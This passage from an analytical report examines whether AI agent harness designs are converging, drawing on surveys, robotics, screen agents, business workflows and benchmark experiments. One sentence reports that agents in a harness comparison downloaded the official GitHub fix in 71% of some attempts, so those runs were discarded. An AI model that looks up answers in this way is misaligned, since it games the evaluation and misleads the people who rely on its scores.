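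Joint training could push towards one design or several, depending on which harnesses developers train in. If each company trains only in its own, several designs can persist, each with a model that suits it. Training across many harnesses makes it easier for them to differ in their tools and memory. But four of the five harnesses that Moonshot can reproduce are among the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied, and all four run on some version of the plain agent loop. A model with that training would be less prepared for a fixed pipeline like Agentless. Designs will therefore probably converge further on the loop and keep varying in parts such as tools and memory.

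Training can also move work from the harness into the model. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) introduced Agent Swarm, in which the model decides how to divide a task among agents that work in parallel. An assessor who looks for a coordination plan in the harness's code could miss a design that the model has learned.

### World models

The best-known challenge to language models comes from Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. The company is developing world models, which learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensor data. LeCun still considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report from a conference in July.

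AMI Labs builds on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, a design that LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder turns camera images into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates what that list will be after a given action. Because the system predicts this list rather than every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. To plan, it can compare the predicted results of several actions and choose the action whose result is closest to its goal.

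LeCun objects that language models predict words without any grounding in the physical world, and that they don't learn from new experiences or remember them. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he also accepts they are becoming very good at writing code and will probably become more useful. But he predicts that they won't reach human-level intelligence. That prediction has become harder to defend in 2026, as GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. Even if he is right, the forecast that most leading agent systems will use language models in 2028 could still hold, because it doesn't require human-level intelligence.

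Companies building world models have raised a lot of money but have no comparable products yet. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first round, and World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product within months. LeCun has given no date for its first world model. In September, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarised a TechCrunch report on how little these companies reveal about their progress.

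Some researchers have also moved from language models to robotics. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes one of them, Louis Castricato, who had studied language models for more than seven years and felt the work was reaching a dead end. If robots count as agent systems, world models could matter much more by 2028 than they would among programming agents alone.

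Even a world-model agent might satisfy the specimen forecast. AMI wants its systems to have persistent memory, and a model that learns from video and other sensors is arguably multimodal. With tools and some reinforcement learning, such an agent would have all four ingredients but be organised very differently. An assessor won't be able to rely on the name either, since LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding.

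### Memory in the weights

The harnesses compared earlier mostly store lasting memories as text. The alternative is to store them in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that learned this way could improve with practice and wouldn't have to use part of its context window for old notes.

This is difficult to offer as a product because new training can overwrite what a model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A company that serves millions of people from one set of weights would also have to keep separate changes for each of them. Errors would be harder to correct too, because an error spread across billions of weights is hard to find and remove, whereas users of Claude Code can open a memory file and delete a mistake.

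Published models still have a fixed date after which their weights contain no new knowledge, April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Fable 5.1. Later events have to reach them through the context window. At the end of 2024, Google researchers described a possible alternative, Titans, in which a small network inside the model keeps learning as the model reads. K3 falls between the two, because most of its attention layers keep a fixed-size state that changes with every token, but that state belongs to a single request and K3's weights stay the same.

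If memory moved into the weights, the assessor would have to decide whether it still counted as memory. There would be no memory file and nothing for the harness to retrieve, so someone reading the source code would conclude that the system had no memory.

### What outsiders can establish

Image input is common among the leading models, and anyone can confirm this from the documentation or by sending a picture. Reinforcement learning also appears to be common, since the developers of at least five of the seven models report using it. Public information isn't enough to determine what share of all leading models use it, which tasks each company trains on, how much each model benefited from that training, or at what point most closed models first learned from images.

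Downloading an open-weight model doesn't solve this, because the weights don't show how the model was trained. If an assessor counted only models whose developers publicly state that they used reinforcement learning on tool-using tasks, the result would partly measure how much developers disclose. K3 would pass, while GPT-6 Astra might fail because OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the tasks, even if both companies trained their models the same way.

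## Checking agents outside programming

Most systems in the source-code studies write software, and programming suits the agent loop unusually well. The files are text, every command reports whether it failed, and tests soon show whether a change worked. Other jobs often lack these advantages, so a design that most programming harnesses share may be rare elsewhere.

### Agents in production

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that organisations use. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The systems did jobs such as processing insurance claims, answering employees' questions and diagnosing outages.

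These agents seem to work much less independently than Claude Code. Pan and colleagues report that 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that 70% use models without further training. But none of the main percentages is based on all 306 responses. The Wilson intervals in the table treat the answers as a random sample, which they weren't.

| Finding | Answers behind it | 95% interval |
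|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person steps in | About 41 of 60 survey answers | 56% to 79% |
| Mainly people evaluate the results | About 23 of 31 survey answers | 57% to 86% |
| No further training of the model | 14 of 20 interviews | 48% to 85% |
| A sequence of steps set in advance | 16 of 20 interviews | 58% to 92% |

Only 86 responses were about systems in production or on trial, and every question was optional. If 26 of the 86 skipped the question about steps, the true share among the 86 could be from 48% to 78%.

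The respondents also selected themselves. Pan and colleagues found interviewees through their professional networks and at events, and advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit, in an online course and on social media. Their main analysis leaves out abandoned systems, so it can't show that fixed steps make a project more likely to succeed. Interviews like these are good evidence of why a team chose a design, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Pan and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence.

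The 68% figure is weak evidence about architecture, because a plain agent loop can also produce a short run. The session that repaired auth.ts used one and took only four turns. The 16 systems that follow fixed sequences are better evidence. One insurance system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step, but not the order of the steps. Only one of the 20 systems explores freely, and it is a programming agent that works in a sandbox.

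The teams counted in the 70% figure did no further training themselves, but most used closed models that the developers had already trained with reinforcement learning. The figure therefore doesn't mean that these systems work without reinforcement learning.

The pattern of building agents without frameworks holds only partly outside programming. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 wrote their own software around the model, but 61% of the survey respondents who answered the question about frameworks used one.

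### Newer surveys and usage data

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 people at the end of 2025, and 57% said their organisations don't fine-tune models. Pan's figure of 70% is higher, but it describes individual systems rather than organisations. LangChain sells tools for building agents, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology.

Surveys by other software companies also report a lot of human control. According to Nylas' *The State of Agentic AI in 2026*, only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval, and Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. None of the three surveys repeated the question about ten steps, so they don't test that result.

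Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses records from the software of more than a thousand customers rather than self-reports. It found that 59% of requests to agents led to a single service call, and 18% led to three or more. Datadog concludes that most agents are still single programs rather than groups of cooperating services. It doesn't make clear how it counts several model calls within one service, so these figures can't be used to work out how many steps an agent takes.

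Datadog also found that the share of organisations using agent frameworks rose from about 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. This looks like the opposite of what the programming harnesses show, partly because the sources define frameworks differently. Datadog counts Vercel's AI SDK as a framework, while Barbaste and colleagues treated the Vercel library that OpenCode uses as an ordinary library.

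### Agents that operate a screen

A screen-operating agent usually receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The harness performs the action and returns a new screenshot. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats this as the same control loop that command-line agents use.

*Lost in Recovery* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such model, EvoCUA-32B, which are close to those of a programming agent. At each step the model must write one short sentence and one tool call. *LUMOS* (2026) describes another system, which acts on identified parts of the interface, such as buttons and text fields. It allows only one action at a time, so that the model has to look at the interface again before continuing. Some earlier systems had more components. Cradle, for example, had separate modules for planning, skills, reflection and memory, according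 to *EchoPath* (2026).

Agents that use a graphical interface differ from programming agents mainly in the feedback they get. A shell command returns text and an exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, but after a click the model has to work out from a screenshot whether anything happened.

Some researchers now put screen control inside a coding-style harness. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) starts from the structure that Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw share and adds 14 desktop tools through MCP. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving its main agent no mouse or keyboard. The agent works on files and application data through code, and calls a subagent when something can only be done on the screen.

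This can help with spreadsheets, for example, where a cell that displays 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number. The two look identical in a screenshot, but code can read the stored formula.

Yang and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8. The design completed 26.9% of the tasks at about $7.80 per task, while the same model in a harness based on screenshots completed 20.6% at about $72. Only 28 tasks needed the screen subagent, but a version that had only code scored 45.9% with partial credit, below the screenshot harness's 54.8%. The coding design therefore carried over to desktop work only after the developers added the screen subagent, which programming agents can usually do without.

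### Robots with slow and fast controllers

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reviewed 89 works and describe three arrangements:

- **One network.** In RT-2 and π0, a single model turns images directly into movements.
- **Dual system.** In GR00T N1, a slow vision-language model passes lists of numbers to a fast action module, and the developers train the two together.
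- **Hierarchy.** In Hi Robot, the slow model writes a subtask in words, and a separately trained controller carries it out.

The split exists because a large model may produce only a few outputs per second, while smooth movement takes tens of commands per second. If the slow part ran twice a second and the motors needed 50 commands a second, each decision would have to cover 25 commands, and the scene might change in the meantime. *Leap-VLA* (2026) states that no earlier model is known to have a fast part that accounts for the age of its information. Programming agents rarely have this problem of outdated information, because a file normally stays the same while the model runs.

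Researchers don't agree on how to categorize these designs. Kadam and Parsa count dual systems as a separate kind. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) groups them with single networks as "monolithic", and *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) puts designs with a slow and a fast part under "hierarchical". The share held by the most common design therefore depends on the categories used, as it does with subagents in coding harnesses.

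Most of these models also keep no memory and act only on the current images, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and can lead a model to rely on misleading cues. A robot built from such a model alone would not match the specimen forecast.

Robot systems resemble coding agents more closely at the higher level, where a model plans the whole job. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), one model orchestrates the job and calls the action model as a tool, giving it instructions in ordinary language. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports that more and more projects separate planning from execution, although their plans are often sketches of a path or lists of positions rather than tool calls. But the system in *DSWAM* (2026) can skip the planner and send the user's instruction straight to the controller.

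Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, deliberately copied the design of coding agents. Their harness, Thea, has a loop, tools, skills and memory, and they tried it on three robot platforms. They also had to build a continually updated description of the objects around the robot and an evaluator that judges whether each action worked. Programming environments already provide equivalents of both.

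Their mathematics shows why the evaluator matters so much. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and nobody checks, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Now suppose an evaluator is right with probability α and the robot gets up to k attempts per step. The chance of getting through one step correctly becomes:

p* = pα × (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

Here r is the chance that the evaluator orders another attempt. For ten steps with p = 85% and up to five attempts each, the results are:

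| Evaluator | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Right 95% of the time | 91% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64% |
| Right half the time | 14% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is optimistic for a robot that keeps missing the cup in the same way. But it explains much about where free loops work. A programming agent's tests are usually a good evaluator, while someone has to build one for a robot.

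### Business workflows with fixed steps

Many business agents have no such evaluator. Pan and colleagues point out that an insurance agent's mistake may become apparent only when a claim loses money. One response is to leave fewer decisions to the model.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform where users automate work by connecting boxes in a diagram. In one workflow, the software checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, and a model sorts new messages into categories such as urgent, inquiry or billing. The model then drafts a reply using a prompt written for that category, and the software saves the draft for the user to send. The model picks the category and writes the reply, but the diagram determines which steps can follow.

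The most common arrangement puts the model between two steps of ordinary logic. Only 23% of the diagrams are straight chains and 19% contain cycles, but the models in them usually have few added components. Of 8,849 configurations of AI components, 37% consist of a model alone, and only 8% consist of just a model, memory and tools. Even with other combinations added, the specimen forecast's full list of components looks uncommon in these diagrams.

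Tang and colleagues found that only 2.8% of the workflows had an explicit human approval step before an outside action. This is hard to reconcile with Nylas's finding that 4% of teams require no approval. But the workflows are public templates. Many are probably examples or tutorials, and a company may add approvals before using one. The researchers also counted only clearly marked approval steps. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for business agents in general.

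*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) draws a more useful distinction from 138 conference talks by practitioners. Systems that automate a whole process often follow predefined steps, while interactive assistants leave more to the model.

### A general harness or a fixed workflow

Shankar's experience suggests the opposite. In *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)*, a general coding harness handles other kinds of work by turning them into programming tasks. The agent writes a Python script to analyse a spreadsheet or build a PowerPoint file. A tool can copy customer accounts from Salesforce into a folder, where the agent searches them like source code.

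**Cost** can favour either a general harness or a fixed workflow. A general harness saves a team from maintaining its own loop, and it lets the agent run a script and read only the final output instead of fifty intermediate results. A fixed workflow may need just one short model call per email, while a loop resends its growing record at each step. Many of Pan's interviewees considered running costs negligible next to the salaries of the experts involved, so cost is probably decisive only for high-volume work.

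Reliability is the strongest argument for having agents follow fixed steps. When Ritchie and colleagues let models work freely as customer-support agents, the best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of 150 tasks. Newer models have since replaced it, and the argument will weaken as models improve. It will probably weaken last where mistakes are hard to detect.

Fixed steps are also easier to audit. Before a workflow runs, a reviewer can read its diagram and require approval at a particular point. When an agent chooses its own steps in a loop, the reviewer can restrict its tools in advance but learns the order of its actions only from the record afterwards.

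**Speed of response** is a constraint for only some agents. In Pan's survey, 66% of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time, but delay was the main problem for voice agents. One team stored common requests with ready-made actions so that its system could skip most of the reasoning. *EchoPath* similarly replays an earlier session for screen agents and calls the agent only when the replay fails. A free loop can thus produce a fixed sequence once a task becomes routine.

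Each design can also contain the other. Pan's insurance system lets the model work freely inside each fixed step. n8n workflows can offer tools to outside agents through MCP, and 14% of the links between AI parts in Tang's data attach a tool to an MCP server. So Shankar may be right about the harness that new projects use while Pan is right about the process around it. Pan's data also ends in November 2025, two months before Shankar's article, so it wouldn't show a later shift.

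Including business agents could also change the result of a forecast. By Barbaste's count, all eleven programming harnesses run on a version of the plain loop. Adding Pan's 20 systems would reduce the share in which the model directs the whole job to at most 15 of 31, or 48%. The resolution criteria would have to state whether a loop inside a fixed workflow counts.

| Kind of agent | Components shared with coding agents | Organisation shared with coding agents |
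|---|---|---|
| Screen-operating agents | Loop and tool calls, sometimes memory and subagents | Mostly: the model chooses each action after seeing the last result |
| Robots with one network | A multimodal model, but usually no memory | Little: the model produces movements directly, without choosing among tools |
| Robots with a slow and a fast part | A multimodal model, sometimes tool calls or memory | Partly: a planner can direct the controller as a tool, but the two run at different speeds |
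| Robots in a harness such as Thea | Loop, tools, skills and memory | Mostly: the loop is the same, with an added scene description and evaluator |
| Fixed business workflows | A model, sometimes tools, less often memory | Little: a designer sets the order, though a step may contain a loop |
| Coding harnesses used for other work | All the main ones | Fully: only the files, tools and instructions change |

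## Testing whether the design changes performance

If one design clearly performs better than the others, developers have a reason to switch to it, and competition should make agent systems more alike. If many designs perform about equally well, developers can keep their own or follow fashion. The most direct test is to hold the model and the tasks fixed and change only the harness. Researchers ran many such experiments in 2026, and the results varied widely. Some found almost no effect, while *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a test of six harnesses in which one small model's score varied by up to 44 percentage points. Much of the disagreement comes from which harnesses the researchers compared and whether they measured how much scores vary by chance.

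### Swapping the whole harness

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They ran three models twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in three harnesses they built. The minimal harness kept the whole record and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one shortened the record, offered fewer tools and gave clearer error messages. The full one also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state.

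| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. No score differed by more than one point between the two runs, so random variation alone does not explain the full harness's lead over the minimal one.

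The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models and harnesses were compared, though. Zhang and colleagues picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and designed the harnesses to differ widely. Their minimal harness was also weaker than it had to be. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 with only a shell tool solved 75.2% of the full benchmark, more than any combination in the table. The two studies used different settings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but some of the gains in the table may come from fixing weaknesses in the baseline.

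In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared three harnesses that people use, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, across seven models. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness with nothing changed. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code, a large commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, a program with a single tool, differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

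The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the easier tasks, apparently because it doesn't continue replies that hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A developer who tested only one of these models could have chosen the wrong harness for the other.

Liu and Han also had to discard their early runs, because agents had downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. When agents have web access, a harness could therefore look better just because it makes the answer easier to find.

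Chance can explain much of the gap between harnesses in some widely repeated results. Zaninotto cites a test in which one model scored between 68% and 88% in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks. If a rerun changes 13% of task outcomes, the scores of eight identical harnesses would typically span about 15 points on a test that small. Liu and Han calculate that even a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

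Four other studies used different kinds of programming work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has 642 software problems. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents chains of requests on the same code. *OS-Bench* (2026) tests whether they can move programs between operating systems, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) covers software issues in harnesses similar to OpenClaw.

| Study | Models and harnesses | Effect of the harness on tasks solved |
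|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 models, 3 harnesses | Explains 0.3% of the variance, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task |
| BOBA | 4 models, 3 harnesses against mini-SWE-agent | No gain with any model, and losses of up to 29 points |
| OS-Bench | 6 models, 3 harnesses | Claude Sonnet 5 ranges from 11.0% to 23.1%, and no harness is best for every model |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | 3 models, 7 harnesses | Substantial differences, with Hermes best for all three models |

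Even the 0.3% in the first row can correspond to a noticeable difference between harnesses. If about half of all attempts succeed, it amounts to a standard deviation of nearly 3 percentage points, while the model's 2.7% amounts to about 8.

Claw-SWE-Bench is the best evidence that one production harness can have a general advantage. If all seven harnesses were equally good, the same one would come first with all three models only about one time in fifty. Liu and Han's comparison didn't include Hermes, so their result and Claw-SWE-Bench's can both be right.

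Harnesses differ more consistently in the number of tokens they use, but which one uses the fewest also depends on the model. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every harness.

### Changing one part at a time

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) changed only how the model accesses its tools. They compared a plain shell with five alternatives that offered roughly the same abilities, such as separate tools for searching and editing, search in ordinary language, and Python code instead of tool calls. Three models each attempted 65 software issues ten times with each interface, for a total of 11,700 sessions.

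The share of attempts that succeeded was similar for all six interfaces, as the researchers expected from their design, but consistency differed more. For example, if design A solves each of two tasks in five of ten attempts, and design B always solves one task and never solves the other, both succeed half the time. But the chance that five attempts picked at random from a task's ten all succeeded, averaged over the two tasks, is 0.4% for A and 50% for B.

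On this measure, adding separate search and editing tools raised the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, from 4.6% to 10.6%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 29.6% to 31.3%. The weak model made far fewer broken edits with the separate tools, which probably explains its larger gain. The Python interface gave similar results to the shell with 42% fewer steps and 56% fewer tokens, so users may have good reasons to prefer one interface even when a leaderboard shows no difference. Tools for writing down hypotheses or thoughts had little effect, because the models mostly recorded what they would have written anyway.

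*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from Hu's classification of 70 projects, tested the effect of adding parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. It used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks that each require an agent to write a whole program. Separate file tools and subagents designed for the benchmark raised the score most reliably, while compaction and general-purpose subagents could lower it. All the parts together raised the score by 7.4 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

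Compaction can hurt performance, but it is common in production harnesses because it lets a session outlast the context window. A feature can therefore spread because users need long sessions, even if it makes the agent slightly worse at tasks that would have fit in the window without it.

### Automatic harness search

Lin and colleagues let AI agents redesign a harness that began with only a shell tool. In each of ten rounds, one agent attempted the tasks, another analysed the logs, and a third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. The software then undid edits that didn't work. All three agents used GPT-5.4, and the whole search took about 32 hours.

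The score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 shell tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. Barbaste and colleagues mistakenly report Codex's 71.9% as the new harness's score on SWE-bench Verified. The new harness solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks in that benchmark, only two more tasks than the shell-only version, though it used 12% fewer tokens.

Those results date from April 2026, and that benchmark is much easier for newer models. Liu and Han's October results imply that Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solves about 93% of SWE-bench Verified, which leaves little room for any harness to stand out.

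Lin and colleagues also added each part of the new harness separately to the shell-only version. The middleware, code that runs around the model's calls, made the agent check its work before finishing.

| Parts added | Score on Terminal-Bench 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | – |
| Memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
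| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but all four parts together gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to several parts making the agent recheck the same work. The loss from the system prompt was about two tasks, too few to conclude that the prompt did harm.

The overall gain is probably somewhat inflated too, because the researchers tuned the harness on the same 89 tasks and reported the best version. But without further changes, the harness also improved the scores of models not used in the search, raising DeepSeek V4 Flash by 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus by 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by 5.1. These tests reused the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified the gain almost disappeared, so the harness transferred better to new models than to new tasks.

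Claw-SWE-Bench also includes an automatic search that raised scores with all three models, again on the tasks used for tuning. Outside programming, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini with automatically built harnesses outscored GPT-5.4 without a harness on all four benchmarks tested.

If independent searches kept finding the same design, that would be strong evidence that the design is better. Lin's search doesn't provide this evidence, because it could edit only seven kinds of component that its framework already defined. An agent had also read public material on coding agents before the first edits, so the edits could be based on existing designs, as human developers' work is.

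### Thirty-five releases of one harness

If developers were steadily finding better designs, newer versions of a harness should solve more tasks with the same model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* followed five harnesses from March 2025 to February 2026 and found that their developers published between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. The researchers tested the performance of only one, Qwen Code, by running 35 of its releases twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the same Qwen model.

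The share of solved tasks averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend, while token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Scores for single releases ranged from 23% to 39%, a spread of 16 points. The two runs disagreed on 12% of outcomes, close to Liu and Han's figure. At that rate, chance alone would spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over only about 10 points. So some releases were probably better than others, but later ones weren't consistently better.

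The experiment is too small to rule out a slow improvement of a few points. A limit of ten minutes per task may also have held back later versions, which took more turns. Much of the new code had purposes other than fixing bugs. For example, one large change added support for more interface languages, which helps users but can't be expected to help the agent fix more bugs in Python projects.

### Whether better models need less harness

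Many engineers expect harnesses to shrink as models improve, because a strong model given a shell can work out what to do without the instructions, special tools and planned sequence of steps that a weak one needs. Results from mini-SWE-agent support this view. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, the developers' own harnesses scored only 2 to 4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

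The gap between simple and complex harnesses has also narrowed. Hu and colleagues found that OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. This is partly because gaps have to narrow as scores approach 100%. But Liu and Han also found only small gaps on the 45 hardest tasks, where Claude Opus 5.5 still had some room to improve. It solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent, 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode.

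On more open-ended work, stronger models sometimes benefit more from a complex harness. Hu and colleagues saw this on ProgramBench and on tasks that use an existing code repository. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* also describes an experiment by Starace on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness, but at the harder level the most capable model gained the most from it. Models may stop needing the harness for familiar tasks, then need it again for harder tasks that weaker models couldn't attempt.

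Dai replies that harnesses are becoming "thinner in coaching, thicker in durability". Coaching means telling the model how to work, and durability means surviving long sessions, for instance by recovering after a crash. The commit histories described earlier fit this account, since developers removed instructions from Deep Agents and added session records and recovery to Pi. Dai applies the claim to developers supervising long sessions at a terminal, and accepts that a harness built only for benchmark runs may never need the durability features.

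The experiments give mixed support to the claim about coaching. Xu's tools for recording thoughts did little, and Lin's new system prompt didn't help. But the most useful single part of Lin's harness was its memory, which consisted of twelve written lessons about situations such as tight performance limits. Those lessons are also coaching, so GPT-5.4 evidently still benefited from specific advice.

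These experiments can hardly test the claim about durability. Benchmark tasks usually start in a fresh environment, with no user to interrupt the work and no old session to resume. Unless something crashes, a harness's ability to recover from a crash doesn't affect its score. Equal scores are therefore compatible with Dai's account but don't confirm it.

The two views imply different kinds of convergence. If harnesses keep shrinking, most systems will become a loop with a shell and be very similar. But they might then lack memory between sessions, as mini-SWE-agent does, so the specimen forecast could fail because the systems had converged on a simpler design. If Dai is right, systems will share a small loop and drop many of the instructions that now differ between them, while their records, recovery and permissions grow. Those parts could also become similar, but customers' requirements,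 copying and standards would contribute more to that than benchmark scores, which give developers little reason to choose the same version.

Competition on performance can still eliminate designs that fall far behind, but which designs those are can change as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that, with GPT-4o, the fixed pipeline Agentless solved 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-agent's loop solved 23.2%. Yet production harnesses now mostly use the loop, as the source-code comparisons showed.

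A design can also perform better because it is already popular, if developers train their models mainly in the most common harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on sessions from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A new design would have to overcome that disadvantage even if it were just as good.

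## Counting how often machine-learning designs have converged before

A forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. For agent systems, the closest cases are other fields of machine learning, where researchers also began with many designs and sometimes settled on one.

The forecaster has to choose the counting rule before looking at the cases, or they can pick a rule that gives the answer they expect. In the count below, a field scores "yes" if one design held more than half of its new leading systems, or of its new papers, for at least four years in a row. This is Anderson and Tushman's test with leading systems in place of sales. A "design" is whatever people in the field treat as one method, such as a convolutional network, rather than a broad family such as neural networks. Each field counts once, even if several designs dominated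 it in turn.

### Twelve fields

| Field | Strongest candidate | Breakthrough, then majority | End of majority | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Convolutional networks | 2012, then 2013–14 | About 2021 | Vision transformers and mixtures of the two | Yes |
| Text | Transformer | 2017, then about 2019 | Still holds | A large minority of mixed designs | Yes |
| Speech recognition | Hidden Markov models | 1975, then the mid-1980s | Mid-2010s | Neural networks for the whole task | Yes |
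| Image generation | Generative adversarial networks | 2014, then about 2016 | About 2021 | Diffusion models | Yes |
| Tabular data | Gradient-boosted trees | 2014, then 2015 | After 2022, if at all | Competition from pretrained networks | Yes |
| Optimisers for language models | Adam and its variant AdamW | 2014, then about 2018 | 2025 or later | Competition from Muon | Yes |
| Software libraries | PyTorch | 2017, then 2019 | Still holds | No successor yet | Yes |
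| Object detection | Two-stage detectors | 2014, no lasting majority | – | One-stage detectors, then transformers | No |
| Graph data | Graph convolutional networks | 2016, no lasting majority | – | Many related networks | No |
| Reinforcement-learning algorithms | Proximal Policy Optimization | 2017, no lasting majority | – | Different methods for different tasks | No |
| Cognitive architectures | None | – | – | Language-model agents | No |
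| Early language-model agents | Self-prompting task loops | 2023, no lasting majority | – | Tool-calling loops | No |

The best evidence of convergence comes from counts of contest entries or papers. In 2012 a convolutional network, which looks for small visual patterns across an image, won the ImageNet recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In the 2014 contest, almost every team used a convolutional network.

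For tabular data, one candidate for convergence is gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The developers of XGBoost, a program that uses this method, reported in 2016 that it appeared in 17 of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of Kaggle, a contest site. But only eight of the 17 used XGBoost alone, and most of the others combined it with neural networks. Counting only those eight lowers the share from 59% to 28%.

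The evidence for PyTorch comes from two groups, researchers and contest winners. Horace He's 2019 count of conference papers compared mentions of PyTorch and TensorFlow, Google's library. At one large vision conference, PyTorch had grown from a minority to 69% of the papers that named either library. Bull's *What wins data competitions?* describes Python, deep learning and PyTorch as "basically a clean sweep" among winners by 2023. Researchers and contest winners may choose differently, but because PyTorch led in both groups, it probably held its majority between 2019 and 2023.

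Two of the "yes" scores are less secure. The first is for generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In their 2021 paper showing diffusion models beating these networks, Dhariwal and Nichol still credited them with the best results on most image-generation tasks. That is stronger evidence for a majority at the end of the period than at its start. The second is for optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. Most of the well-known language models whose developers described their training from 2018 to 2024 used Adam or AdamW, but developers of closed models often didn't say which optimiser they used.

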